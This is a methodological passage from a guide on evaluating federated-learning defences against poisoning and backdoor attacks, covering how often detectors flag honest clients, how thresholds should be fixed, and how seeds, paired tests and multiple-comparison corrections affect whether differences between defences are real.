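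With only ten malicious clients out of 100, the second step would require about 94,000 rounds, so the only practical way to see the effect of a round with a malicious majority is to force one. If a curve is still moving when the runs reach the limit, the paper should report that the result had not settled and which way it was moving.

### Curves to publish

A paper should plot accuracy against rounds for plain averaging and every defence, with and without the attack, on the same axes. Backdoor tests need a second plot of the attack success rate that marks when the attacker joins and leaves. The experimenter should evaluate the model after every round, at least in the scoring window and around any forced bad round, because testing every tenth round can easily miss a short collapse.

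Two more curves help readers interpret these. The number of malicious clients in each round shows whether a sudden drop came after the server happened to sample unusually many of them. The length of the combined update, after the server applies its step size, shows whether the model was still changing when accuracy levelled off. Smoothing makes the plots easier to read but can hide collapses, so the unsmoothed values belong in a downloadable file. Readers who prefer a different number of rounds can then score the defences at round 50, 200 or 900 and check whether their order changes.

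## Measuring how often honest clients are flagged

A detector can repeatedly exclude a few honest clients while the shared model's accuracy hardly changes, so an experimenter has to count the exclusions directly. Papers usually report one false-positive rate, but this can refer to any of several quantities, which may differ by a factor of ten or more in the same run.

### Three flagging rates

- The **per-round rate** is the share of honest updates that the server flags, averaged over rounds.
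- The **ever-flagged share** is the share of honest clients that the server flags at least once during the run.
- The **removal share** is the share of honest clients that the server permanently excludes.

If the server flags each honest client with probability q in each round, independently of other rounds, the expected share of honest clients flagged at least once in T rounds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

| Per-round rate | Ever flagged in 10 rounds | In 50 rounds | In 200 rounds |
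|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

With 80 honest clients, a false-positive rate of 1% and 200 rounds, the server makes about 160 false flags, and about 69 of the 80 clients receive at least one. At the same reported rate, a server that only ignores each flagged update loses 1% of the honest clients' work, while one that removes a client at its first flag has lost about 87% of its honest clients by round 200.

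Only rounds that a client joins count towards this total. When the server samples ten of 100 clients per round, each client joins about 20 rounds of a 200-round run, and the share of honest clients ever flagged is 18% instead of 87%. A paper that reports this share must therefore also report how often clients took part.

### Errors that fall on the same clients

When clients hold heterogeneous data, whether a client is flagged in one round is unlikely to be independent of whether it is flagged in another. A hospital with unusual patients sends unusual updates in every round, so a detector that flags it once will probably flag it again. The table shows three ways the same per-round flag rate of 1% could arise among 80 honest clients.

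| How the errors fall | Clients ever flagged in 50 rounds | Rounds lost by each affected client |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every client | about 32 | 1% |
| 10% for eight clients, none for the rest | 8 | 10% |
| 80% for one client, none for the rest | 1 | 80% |

The share of honest clients ever flagged falls as the errors become concentrated on fewer clients, so the last case looks best by that measure. But it is by far the worst case for the one client affected. If that client is the only hospital treating a certain disease, the model may never learn to recognise the disease. A paper should therefore report the flagging rate of each honest client, or at least the highest few rates, and show whether the rates rise with a client's label distance.

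### Pairing false positives with misses

Heterogeneity can also stop a detector from flagging anyone. In the FEMNIST tests by Khan and colleagues, which added slight noise to the images or labels, FLDetector flagged no clients, honest or malicious, so its false-positive rate was 0. With 60 malicious clients among 300, a detector that flags no one still classifies 80% of clients correctly, so readers could not tell from its false-positive rate or overall detection accuracy that it had missed every malicious client.

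The adaptive attack on FLDetector produced the opposite problem in some settings. In this attack, each malicious client sends the update the server predicts for it, plus a deviation as long as the average distance between the clients' predicted and actual updates. The table gives the results with 20% malicious clients. The last column shows the malicious share among the clients that remain after the server removes everyone it flagged.

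| Dataset and algorithm | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Malicious share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | 45% | 100% | 31% |
| MNIST, FedAvg | 1% | 100% | 20% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedSGD | 62% | 30% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg | 6% | 100% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST, either | 0% | 100% | 20% |

For an attacker share a, a false-positive rate f and a miss rate m, the share after removal is

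a·m / (a·m + (1 − a)(1 − f))

This is lower than a only if f + m is less than 1. On MNIST with FedSGD, the two rates add up to 1.45. Out of 100 clients, the server would remove 36 honest ones and no malicious ones, leaving the attacker with a larger share than before.

Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on MNIST with four different attacker shares. At all four, the false-positive rate was 39% to 48% with FedSGD and at most 2% with FedAvg. An experimenter who used only FedAvg could have concluded that FLDetector rarely flags honest clients.

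The attack may cause the high rates by giving malicious clients average suspicion scores. If the server still divides the scores into two clusters, the higher cluster may contain only honest clients. But the results for the adaptive attack include no run without an attacker, so they don't show how many of these false flags the attack caused.

### What flagging errors do to a repaired model

FedRecover needs a detector to identify which clients to leave out while it repairs a model. Khan and colleagues tested how much detection errors matter on FEMNIST with 300 clients. They set both error rates, for flagging honest clients and for missing malicious ones, to values between 0.1 and 0.5. The model reached 82% accuracy without an attack and 66% after one. With both error rates at 0.3, the repair raised accuracy by only one point, to 67%. Starting the repair with 20 rounds of exact client updates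 instead of 10 raised this to 70%.

Detection errors explain only part of the 15-point gap between 82% and 67%. Even with no attack during the repair, FedRecover stayed below the original accuracy. Khan and colleagues put that shortfall at 11 points in one place, but elsewhere they report 74% for the repaired model, which implies a shortfall of eight. Detection errors therefore account for about four to seven of the 15 points.

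With both rates at 0.3, the server removes 72 honest clients and keeps 18 malicious ones, and the attacker's share of clients falls from 20% to about 10%. With both at 0.5, the share stays at 20%, the same as if the server had removed half the clients at random. In that case, every client's accuracy after the repair was below the 66% that the shared model had before it.

Khan and colleagues blame the malicious clients that escaped detection, but losing honest clients also removes data. The rates of false flags and misses rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Two more runs would separate them, one with only false flags and one with only misses.

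### How many flagged clients are malicious

The probability that a flagged client is malicious depends heavily on the share of clients that are malicious. The table assumes 1,000 clients and a detector that flags 90% of malicious clients and 5% of honest ones.

| Attacker share | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Flagged clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
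| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. When 20% of clients are malicious, the usual choice in simulations, removing flagged clients looks sensible. When 1% are malicious, more than five out of six removals hit honest clients. For 82% of flags to be correct at 1%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, which is 25 times lower than its current rate.

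Precision (the share of flags that are correct) measured with 20% malicious clients is therefore a poor guide to precision in a federation with a lower share of attackers. The false-positive and miss rates apply better to other settings, although the attacker share can change them too. An operator can also use these rates to recalculate the last column for the attacker share they expect.

### What zero false flags can show

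Low false-positive rates are hard to measure in a small simulation. In a test with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the server might flag none of the 80 honest ones. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.7% at the 95% confidence level, because a server with that rate would flag no honest clients in about 5% of such tests. This calculation treats the clients as independent. Lowering the limit to 1% requires about 300 honest clients with no false flags.

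Running more rounds is a weak substitute for more clients. Over 100 rounds, 80 clients send 8,000 honest updates, and the same formula would put the limit at 0.04%. But the updates come from the same 80 datasets, so they aren't independent tests. If one client in 200 has data that triggers a flag, the simulation may contain no such client however long it runs. Repeating the test with new data splits or newly chosen FEMNIST writers covers more kinds of client.

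### A theoretical limit on false flags

A mathematical bound could make such large tests unnecessary if its assumptions held. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer one for their detector, CustodianFL, in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*. In each round, the server first checks whether any client's model points in an unusual direction compared with the last shared model or with the client's own previous model. If one does, the server scores every client by its model's distance from the last shared model. It then removes clients whose score exceeds μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that round's scores and λ is a setting.

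If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that the server flags a given honest client is at most

e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

At λ = 2 this limit is 2.7%, which is high for a long run even if it holds in every round. With independent errors at that rate, the server would flag 75% of honest clients at least once in 50 rounds in which it calculated scores.

The table compares the bound with the exact normal probability. The last column gives a separate limit, which applies because μ and σ are calculated from only ten scores, the default number of clients in the experiments.

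| λ | Bound | Exact normal probability | Most clients out of ten that the server can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 31% | 7 |
| 1 | 24% | 16% | 4 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0 |

With λ = 3 and ten clients, the server can never flag a client, because no score can be three standard deviations above the mean of all ten. The false-positive rate is therefore always zero and the miss rate is always 100%. With λ = 2, the server can catch at most one malicious client per round.

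Han and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for most of their experiments, after tests in which four of the ten clients were malicious. That choice makes sense under a heavy attack. If six honest clients score 0 and four malicious ones score 1, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.52. The cut-off is then 0.66 for λ = 0.5, which separates the two groups, and 1.43 for λ = 2, which misses every attacker. But if all ten clients are honest and their scores are normal, λ = 0.5 flags about three of them whenever the scoring stage runs, and the 2.7% limit doesn't apply to this default.

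The measure used to choose λ also combines the two kinds of error. It divides the number of malicious submissions caught by the sum of that number, the false flags and all malicious submissions, so a perfect detector scores 0.5. In a 100-round run with 400 malicious submissions and 600 honest ones, catching all 400 with 100 false flags gives 0.44. Catching 320 with no false flags gives the same score, although the false-positive rate is zero instead of 17%.

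The assumption that scores are normally distributed is weakest when clients are heterogeneous. Suppose nine hospitals score 1.0 and a tenth, with unusual patients, scores 2.0. The mean is 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the cut-off at λ = 2 is 1.73. If the pattern persists, the server flags the tenth hospital every time it calculates scores, so the per-round rate is 10%, nearly four times the bound.

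Han and colleagues argue that the central limit theorem brings clients' models close to a normal distribution, especially with at least 30 clients. But the theorem applies to sums and averages of many values, so adding clients doesn't make the differences between individual clients normally distributed. If the experimenter knows only the true mean and standard deviation of the honest scores, Cantelli's inequality gives the best general upper limit on the share of honest clients flagged, which is 1/(1 + λ²), or 20% at λ = 2.

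The initial directional check may prevent many false flags, because the server skips the scoring stage when no client's update points in an unusual direction. However, a single unusual update triggers scoring for every client. A run without an attacker would show how often this happens and which clients the server then removes.

### Permanent removal and cumulative penalties

The harm from a false flag also depends on what the server does next. FLDetector removes flagged clients permanently. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a more forgiving rule as part of a defence against backdoors. Each client starts with a penalty score of zero. The server adds p to the score when it flags the client and subtracts r when it doesn't, but never lets the score fall below zero. In the paper's written description, the server excludes any client with a positive score from aggregation, but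 in the pseudocode it excludes only clients whose score reaches a threshold. The server can also permanently ban clients whose score rises above a set level.

Suppose the server flags an honest client in a fraction q of the rounds it joins. On average, its score changes by qp − (1 − q)r per round, so it keeps rising if

q > r/(p + r)

With p = 5r, that limit is one round in six. Below it, the client loses a fraction (p/r) · q/(1 − q) of its rounds in the long run, assuming that flags are independent and any positive score excludes a client. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

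| Rounds in which the server flags the client | Rounds lost if the server ignores only flagged updates | Rounds lost with penalties, p = 5r | Average rounds lost in a 200-round run if the first flag is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 57% |
| 5% | 5% | 26% | 91% |
| 20% | 20% | close to 100% | 98% |

Penalties are much less severe than permanent removal for a client that the server rarely flags, but they have nearly the same effect on a client with persistently unusual data. A client flagged 20% of the time could still contribute in 80% of rounds under the simplest rule, whereas the penalties eventually exclude it.

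DROP's clustering step makes this outcome more likely. It always divides the updates into two groups and treats one as suspect, so the server flags at least one client in every round, even if all of them are honest. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 25 of the 50 clients took part in each round. If the suspect group contained five of those 25, the average flagging rate would be 20%, above the limit for p = 5r. The limit depends on p and r, so a paper has to report both alongside the false-positive rate.

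The penalties are meant for rounds in which malicious clients outnumber honest ones and the clustering step marks the wrong group. Syros and colleagues estimate that this happens in about a third of rounds when 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 20. The exact probability of a malicious majority is 10%, and ties occur in another 12% of rounds. Their estimate comes from a formula they present as a lower bound, but the true probability is below it.

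The lower figure helps their case. Ignoring ties, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in only about 7% of the rounds an honest client joins. If honest clients were alike and the clustering step otherwise made no mistakes, penalties with p = 5r would exclude honest clients for part of the run but wouldn't build up indefinitely. Malicious clients would be flagged in at least 70% of their rounds, and their scores would keep growing.

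DROP kept the average attack success rate at 1.93% across ten training configurations. That figure reflects the whole defence, including a later step that retrains the model on synthetic data to remove backdoors. It doesn't measure how many honest clients the penalties excluded.

### Flags when nobody attacks

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors both with and without an attack, a comparison that most of the tests above lack. In the attacked runs, 30% of clients were malicious. All clients took part in every round, which suits detectors that rely on each client's history. The server ignored a flagged update for that round only. The published figures are per-round rates averaged over all rounds, so they don't show how many clients the server flagged at least once.

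For the first 25 or 30 rounds, their own detector, SafeFL, clusters the clients' models and averages the largest cluster. The server then uses the resulting sequence of shared models to generate 100 synthetic examples and measures each client's loss on them. The SafeFL-CL version clusters these losses and keeps the clients in the largest cluster, while SafeFL-ML flags every client whose loss is above the median.

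The table shows false-positive rates with no attack and under the Trim attack, a static attack tailored to the trimmed mean. With no attack, every flag is false, so the rate is one minus the detection accuracy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, Trim | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Trim | FEMNIST, no attack | FEMNIST, Trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 28% | 43% | 26% | 39% | 26% |
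| FLDetector | 35% | 5% | 48% | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The false-positive rates under attack come from the column that the paper labels as misses, because the two columns seem to be swapped. On STL-10, another image dataset, the paper lists FLDetector with a false-positive rate of 100%, a miss rate of 0% and a detection accuracy of 70% under a combined attack. Those two rates would mean that it flagged every client, which would give an accuracy of only 30%, because 30% of clients are malicious. An accuracy of 70% fits a detector that flagged no one. Other entries also match their stated accuracies only if the columns are swapped.

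On these figures, a test with only the Trim attack would give FLDetector a false-positive rate of 1% on MNIST, although it flags nearly half of the clients when nobody attacks. A likely reason is that the detector can separate malicious updates when they form a clear group, but may divide the honest clients when there is no such group. FLDetector's model still reached 96% accuracy on MNIST without an attack, so accuracy on an easy dataset would hardly have revealed the problem. On CIFAR-10, FLAME's model was more accurate under the Trim attack (77%) than without an attack (72%).

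SafeFL-CL's rates are much lower, but they aren't always zero. After the same correction, it flagged 6% of honest clients on CIFAR-10 and 9% on FEMNIST under an attack that Dou and colleagues call adaptive. FEMNIST had 210 honest clients, so about 19 were flagged in each round. Even a rate that rounds to zero can matter over many rounds. A detection accuracy printed as 1.00 could be as low as 99.5%, which would mean seven or eight false flags per client over the 1,500 rounds of the CIFAR-10 test. This is harmless under SafeFL's rule, which ignores only the current update, but it would not be if flagged clients were removed permanently.

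The results for SafeFL-ML raise doubts about the whole comparison. When all losses are distinct, its median rule flags half of the clients in every round, so its detection accuracy with no attack should be about 50%. The paper reports 94% on CIFAR-10. When 30% of clients are malicious, the rule flags 50 of every 100 clients, and at least 20 of those must be honest, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. The paper reports 90% under the Trim attack. Either the experiments used a different rule or the figures are wrong.

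Results for FLDetector on FEMNIST also conflict. Dou and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% under the Trim attack, whereas Khan and colleagues found that it missed every attacker. The two tests differed in attacker share, training procedure and the noise added to the data, so we can't tell which difference matters. The attack-free results are a good reason to test every detector without attackers, but they are weak evidence about the exact rates or the ranking.

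### Fixing the threshold beforehand

Most detectors have a threshold that trades false flags for misses. An experimenter who chooses it after seeing the attacked run can often find a value that separates the honest and malicious clients in that run, which makes both error rates look excellent. The operator of a real system can't choose it this way, because they have no labels showing which clients are malicious. The experimenter should therefore set the threshold as follows.

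1. Run training without an attacker, using the same kind of data split, participation and number of rounds as in the main test. Record every client's score in every round.
2. Choose an acceptable per-round rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold that produces it.
3. Keep the threshold fixed and start new runs with different splits and seeds, both with and without an attacker.
4. Report the false-positive rate from both sets of runs and the miss rate from the attacked ones.

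Miss rates are easier to compare when two detectors have the same false-positive rate in the calibration runs. Some rules can't reach the chosen rate. For example, a median rule always flags about half of the clients, and the paper should simply report that. The new attack-free runs also test the calibration, because a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on one split may give 5% on another. An operator can rarely be certain that past training had no attackers, so a further run could add a few malicious clients to the calibration data and measure how far the threshold moves.

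The attack-free runs should last as long as the attacked ones and include strongly heterogeneous splits. For each client, the experimenter should record the number of rounds it joined, the number of times it was flagged, the round in which the server removed it (if any) and its label distance. These records are enough to calculate all three flagging rates and to identify the clients that receive most of the false flags. If the server removes clients permanently, the experimenter should also report how much of each class's training data was lost with the honest clients, because removing 2% of them could remove every example of a rare class.

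## Repeating runs and judging whether a difference is real

Every accuracy, attack success rate and flagging rate from a simulation depends partly on chance. Repeating the test with another random seed changes these results, sometimes by more than the gap between two defences. An experimenter who runs each defence once can't tell how much of that gap is due to chance.

### What a seed changes

In most simulations, the seed determines at least five things:

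- the model's initial weights
- the division of the data among clients
- which clients are malicious
- which clients the server samples in each round
- the order in which each client works through its data

Some attacks and defences make random choices of their own, such as the shuffling in bucketing.

Published experiments often vary some of these and hold the rest fixed. Mozaffari and colleagues ran each test with five seeds but reused one saved Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10. When the attacker controlled a single real client, it was always the first on the list, which had one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes. Another client might have given the attacker much better data, and the five runs can't show how much that would have mattered.

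Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, trained a model to predict how many operating cycles a jet engine has left. Two of their four clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. The single attacker was always client 3, whose engines had two types of fault, so the results don't cover an attacker whose engines had only one.

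The next table uses invented numbers to show what an experimenter misses by varying only one source. If the sources act independently, as assumed here, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up.

| What changes between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and batch order | 1.0 points |
| Client sampling | 1.0 points |
| Data split | 2.0 points |
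| Choice of malicious clients | 1.5 points |
| All of these | 2.9 points |

Changing only the initial weights and batch order between runs would give a spread of 1.0 points, about a third of the true figure. The average of 100 such runs would appear precise to a tenth of a point, but it would still typically be off by 2.7 points because all 100 runs share the same data split, attackers and sequence of sampled clients.

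Changing every source of randomness with each seed takes no more runs than changing only one. It doesn't show which source causes the most variation, but that is rarely needed to judge which defence is better.

### Why rounds are not repeats

Each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, so accuracy scores from neighbouring rounds are similar, and the last 100 scores of a long run are not equivalent to 100 repeats. If the correlation between neighbouring rounds is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further round, 100 scores carry about as much information as 100 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or roughly five, independent ones.

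Even those five share the same data split and the same malicious clients, so they don't show how much the whole curve would shift with another seed.

*Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (2023) correctly treats each run as one observation. It averages the last ten of 200 rounds into one score per run and uses three seeds, which gives three observations instead of 30.

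### How much scores vary

Several papers on federated learning without attackers report the spread between seeds. *FedGPS* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for three training seeds, with different initial weights and client sampling for each. In some settings, the results varied by two points or more. *Robust Training of Federated Models with Extremely Label Deficiency* (2024) gives standard deviations over three seeds for FedAvg with few labelled examples. They are 0.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 1.5 on CIFAR-10, and 5.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

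These figures are rough, because with three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from half the calculated value to six times it. They still suggest that a two-point lead based on one run of each defence is weak evidence.

Attacks can greatly change the spread. The table shows five results from Mozaffari and colleagues. "Hijacked" means that all malicious clients are real clients the attacker took over.

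| Setting | Accuracy | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean, 5% fake clients | 84.9% | 0.1 |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean, 20% hijacked | 68.1% | 2.0 |
| FEMNIST, multi-Krum, 30% hijacked | 47.8% | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10, median, 20% malicious, one of them real | 13.3% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, median, 30% hijacked | 10.0% | 0.0 |

The spread between repeated runs is small when the attack does little harm and zero when every run ends at the level of random guessing. It is largest between these extremes, probably because small chance differences in sampling then determine whether the model withstands the attack. The spread in attack-free runs is therefore not a reliable estimate of the spread under attack.

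The "±" here is the standard deviation across five runs, but Mozaffari and colleagues print it beside the median of those runs, not the mean. It is also calculated from each run's best round, so it doesn't show how much the final models varied.

Papers use "±" for different quantities, including the standard deviation, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval. *MedFL-Stress* (2026), a study of brain-scan models trained across hospitals, prints 95% intervals. With five runs and a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the standard error of the mean is 0.9 and the 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 2.5. If a paper prints "± 0.9" for five runs without defining it, the defence's results could have a standard deviation of 0.9 points or, if 0.9 is the standard error, 2.0 points.

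### How often papers repeat their runs

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many defence papers repeat their runs, and the survey by Khan and colleagues doesn't provide one. Zhang and colleagues report their benchmark averages without any measure of spread.

In a comparison table, Mitra and colleagues list their own study alongside nine earlier ones on federated learning for engines and industrial equipment, and mark only their own as reporting at least three seeds with their variance. This suggests that single runs are common in this area, but several of the nine studies don't involve attackers, so the table isn't a sample of defence papers.

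### Comparing defences on the same seeds

Some seeds produce an easy data split or weak attackers, and every defence scores well on them. A paired comparison removes much of this shared variation. The experimenter runs both defences on the same seed, with the same data split, initial weights, malicious clients and sampled clients, and analyses the difference within each pair.

| Seed | Defence A | Defence B | Gain |
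|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 70.1% | −1.1 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 69.0% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 75.5% | 75.7% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 68.3% | 72.1% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 73.0% | 75.1% | 2.1 |
| Mean | 70.4% | 72.4% | 2.0 |

In this invented example, the five gains have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The 95% confidence interval for the true mean gain is

2.0 ± 2.776 × 2.5/√5

or about −1.1 to 5.1. The factor 2.776 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for having estimated the standard deviation from only five pairs. Treating the ten scores as two unrelated groups would give a much wider interval, from about −3.5 to 7.5.

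The paired interval includes zero, so these runs don't establish that B is better. They don't show that the defences are equally good either, since a gain of five points is also compatible with the data.

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, provide a real case. They tested defences for systems that detect intrusions in network traffic, using ten clients and six seeds. At alpha = 0.1, the backdoor's success rate averaged 48% with their own aggregation rule, RepGuard, and 86% with FLTrust, with standard deviations of 31 and 15 points. Without pairing, the standard error of the 38-point gap would be about 14 points. Their paired t-test gives p = 0.008, which implies a standard error of about 9 and an interval from roughly 15 to 61 points. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two rules were equally good.)

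Giving both programs the same seed is not enough to pair their runs. If one defence shuffles clients or adds noise, it uses up random numbers, and the server may then sample different clients in later rounds. *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation* avoids this by saving the sequence of sampled clients and loading it for every algorithm. An experimenter testing defences should also save the list of malicious clients. An adaptive attacker will still send different updates to each defence, but it should control the same clients and data in every run.

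### Tests that cannot succeed

Many papers use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead of the paired t-test because it doesn't assume that the differences follow a normal distribution. It ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. With few pairs, the test has only a few possible outcomes, which limits how small the p-value can be.

| Pairs | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
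|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

With five pairs, the test can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if one defence wins every time by 60 points. Mitra and colleagues used it with five seeds to check whether a backdoor changed the model's error on clean data. They found p = 0.625 and described clean accuracy as "statistically unchanged". They warn that a non-significant result isn't evidence of equality and mention low power, but the problem is worse than that because no data from five seeds could have given a significant result.

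To show that an attack or defence leaves accuracy nearly unchanged, the experimenter should choose the largest acceptable change, such as one percentage point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit in either direction.

The two tests can also lead to different conclusions. For the gap between RepGuard and FLTrust, Tusar and Sazid report p = 0.06 with the Wilcoxon test and 0.008 with the t-test. With six pairs, a value of 0.06 fits a result in which RepGuard won on five seeds and lost on one, by a smaller margin than any of its wins. The experimenter should choose the test before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever gives the preferred answer.

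### How many pairs are enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. In the five-pair example, suppose the true gain is 2.0 points and the standard deviation of the differences is 2.5. A t-test then has a power of about 28%, so nearly three out of four such experiments would miss the gain. The table gives the number of pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% level, assuming the same standard deviation.

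| True gain | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 50 |
| 2 points | 15 |
| 3 points | 8 |
| 5 points | 5 |
| 10 points | 3 |

When the gain is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. An experimenter should therefore first decide what size of difference would matter. If nobody would switch defences for one point of accuracy, there is no reason to run 50 pairs to detect it.

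The calculation depends on the standard deviation, which a small pilot estimates poorly. If five pairs give a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 1.5 to 7.2. Detecting a two-point gain could take anywhere from seven to about 100 pairs.

Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. With five pairs and a measured standard deviation of 2.5 points, only an average gain above 3.1 points is significant. If the true gain is 2.0 points, any such result overstates it by more than half. A larger follow-up will then usually find a smaller gain, even if both studies were run correctly.

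Tusar and Sazid saw this kind of shrinkage when they extended a pilot from three seeds to six. RepGuard's backdoor success rate at alpha = 0.1 rose from 36% to 48%, so the three new seeds averaged about 60%. On another dataset, the pilot had shown a large and significant advantage over FLTrust, which disappeared with six seeds. They now require six seeds throughout.

Six seeds are better than three, but the table shows that six are still too few to detect small gains. Adding seeds after looking at the results can also make false positives more likely. If researchers test at the halfway point, stop if the result is significant and otherwise double the number of runs, they have about an 8% chance of a false positive when the defences are equal, instead of 5%. Fixing the number of seeds in advance avoids this problem.

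### Picking the winner

Suppose 17 defences are equally good and an experimenter runs each of them once. Their scores will still differ by chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the common mean. With a standard deviation of two points between runs, the winner would appear 3.6 points better than the typical defence. Averaging five runs per defence would reduce that gap to 1.6 points.

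In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the order of the top three defences on IID MNIST data could easily be due to chance. The 22-point gap between FLTrust and DnC on the Dirichlet split is much harder to explain that way, because results would have to vary very widely between runs to produce it.

The same effect arises when someone chooses the best of several settings for one defence. Mitra and colleagues disclose an example in their own study. Before testing attacks, they looked for ways to help honest clients whose engines fail differently. They tried three settings of FedProx, which penalises clients for drifting away from the shared model, and three ways of reweighting clients. They ran all six on only seed 42. They then ran the best option from each group on seeds 42, 43 and 44 and reported the average.

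One of the three runs in that average is therefore the run used to select the setting. Mitra and colleagues call the resulting bias mild and the average optimistic. If three settings are equally good and their scores vary independently, the winner's score on the selection seed is on average 0.85 standard deviations above its expected score, which raises a three-run average by 0.28 standard deviations. Selecting on seed 42 and reporting seeds 43 to 45 would remove the bias and require one extra run per winner.

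The baseline is a bigger problem, because Mitra and colleagues ran plain averaging with only one seed, 42, in this comparison. The table gives the typical prediction error in cycles, so lower is better.

| Method | Seeds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, as used in the comparison | 42 | 17.95 |
| Best reweighting | 42–44 | 17.49 |
| Best FedProx setting | 42–44 | 17.07 |
| Plain averaging, from the attack experiments | 42–46 | 16.59 |

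The first three rows suggest that both remedies improve on plain averaging. The last row comes from attack-free runs in what appears to be the same setting, and it beats both of them. If the seed-42 run is one of those five, the other four average 16.25, so seed 42 was simply an unlucky one for plain averaging. Running all the methods on the same seeds might well have reversed the conclusion that FedProx and reweighting help. The study's preferred remedy, which gives each client its own output layers, has an error of 15.02 and would probably stay ahead, though by about 1.6 cycles instead of 2.9. (Its score averages the clients' own results, so the comparison isn't exact.)

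### Making many comparisons

When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20. If someone compares 17 useless defences with plain averaging, the probability of at least one false "significant" improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%, if the tests are independent. Sharing a baseline makes the tests correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat but doesn't solve the problem. Comparing all 17 defences with each other takes 136 tests, of which about seven would be significant by chance.

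The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 17 tests, a p-value then has to be below 0.0029. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/17, the next with 0.05/16 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

Some published results are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. *MedFL-Stress* compared three training methods with FedAvg on five shared seeds and found one significant difference, that FedProx did worse than FedAvg for the hospital with the poorest results (p = 0.019). The threshold for three tests is 0.0167, so the result narrowly misses it. Tusar and Sazid's p = 0.008 comes from one of eight conditions (four values of alpha and four numbers of attackers), and it also misses the threshold for eight tests, which is 0.00625.

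Neither result is necessarily wrong. Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce false positives but make real differences harder to detect, which is a serious drawback with only five or six seeds. Naming one main comparison before running anything is usually better, such as the new defence against the best existing one under the worst attack. That comparison can use the full 5% threshold, and the paper can present the rest as exploratory.

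Results that share seeds also provide less evidence than the same number of independent results. In the aircraft-engine study, Krum's average error was 23.81 cycles, with a standard deviation of 10.01, under each of three attacks. Mitra and colleagues explain that Krum tended to select the same client on a given seed whichever attack it faced. The three results therefore provide little more evidence than one would.

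### Averages that hide collapses

Krum's error was about 19 cycles in four of its five runs and about 41 in the fifth, where it had picked an honest client whose model fitted the data badly. Its average of 23.81 therefore doesn't represent any of the runs. Under the label-flipping attack, the trimmed mean had an average error of 21.71 with a standard deviation of only 1.33. That average is lower than Krum's, although Krum probably did better on four of the five seeds. Krum's model from the fifth seed would be dangerous to use.

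The results of a backdoor test in the same study varied even more. With private output layers for each client but no robust aggregation, the attack success rate for honest clients averaged 63% over five runs, which ranged from 14% to 100%. The 14% run used a model saved at round 11, probably before it had fully learned the backdoor. A reader who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that private output layers stop the attack about a third of the time.

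A median can also hide unusual runs. For the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 20% hijacked clients, Mozaffari and colleagues report a median of 10.00% and a standard deviation of 4.13. At least three of the five runs must therefore have done no better than guessing, while one or two did clearly better. A single run at about 19% or 20% would account for the spread.

The t-based interval is unreliable for results like these because it assumes roughly normal differences. A plot with one dot per run shows the pattern and takes little space for five or ten runs. The paper should also report the worst run and the share of runs that collapsed, using a definition of collapse fixed in advance.

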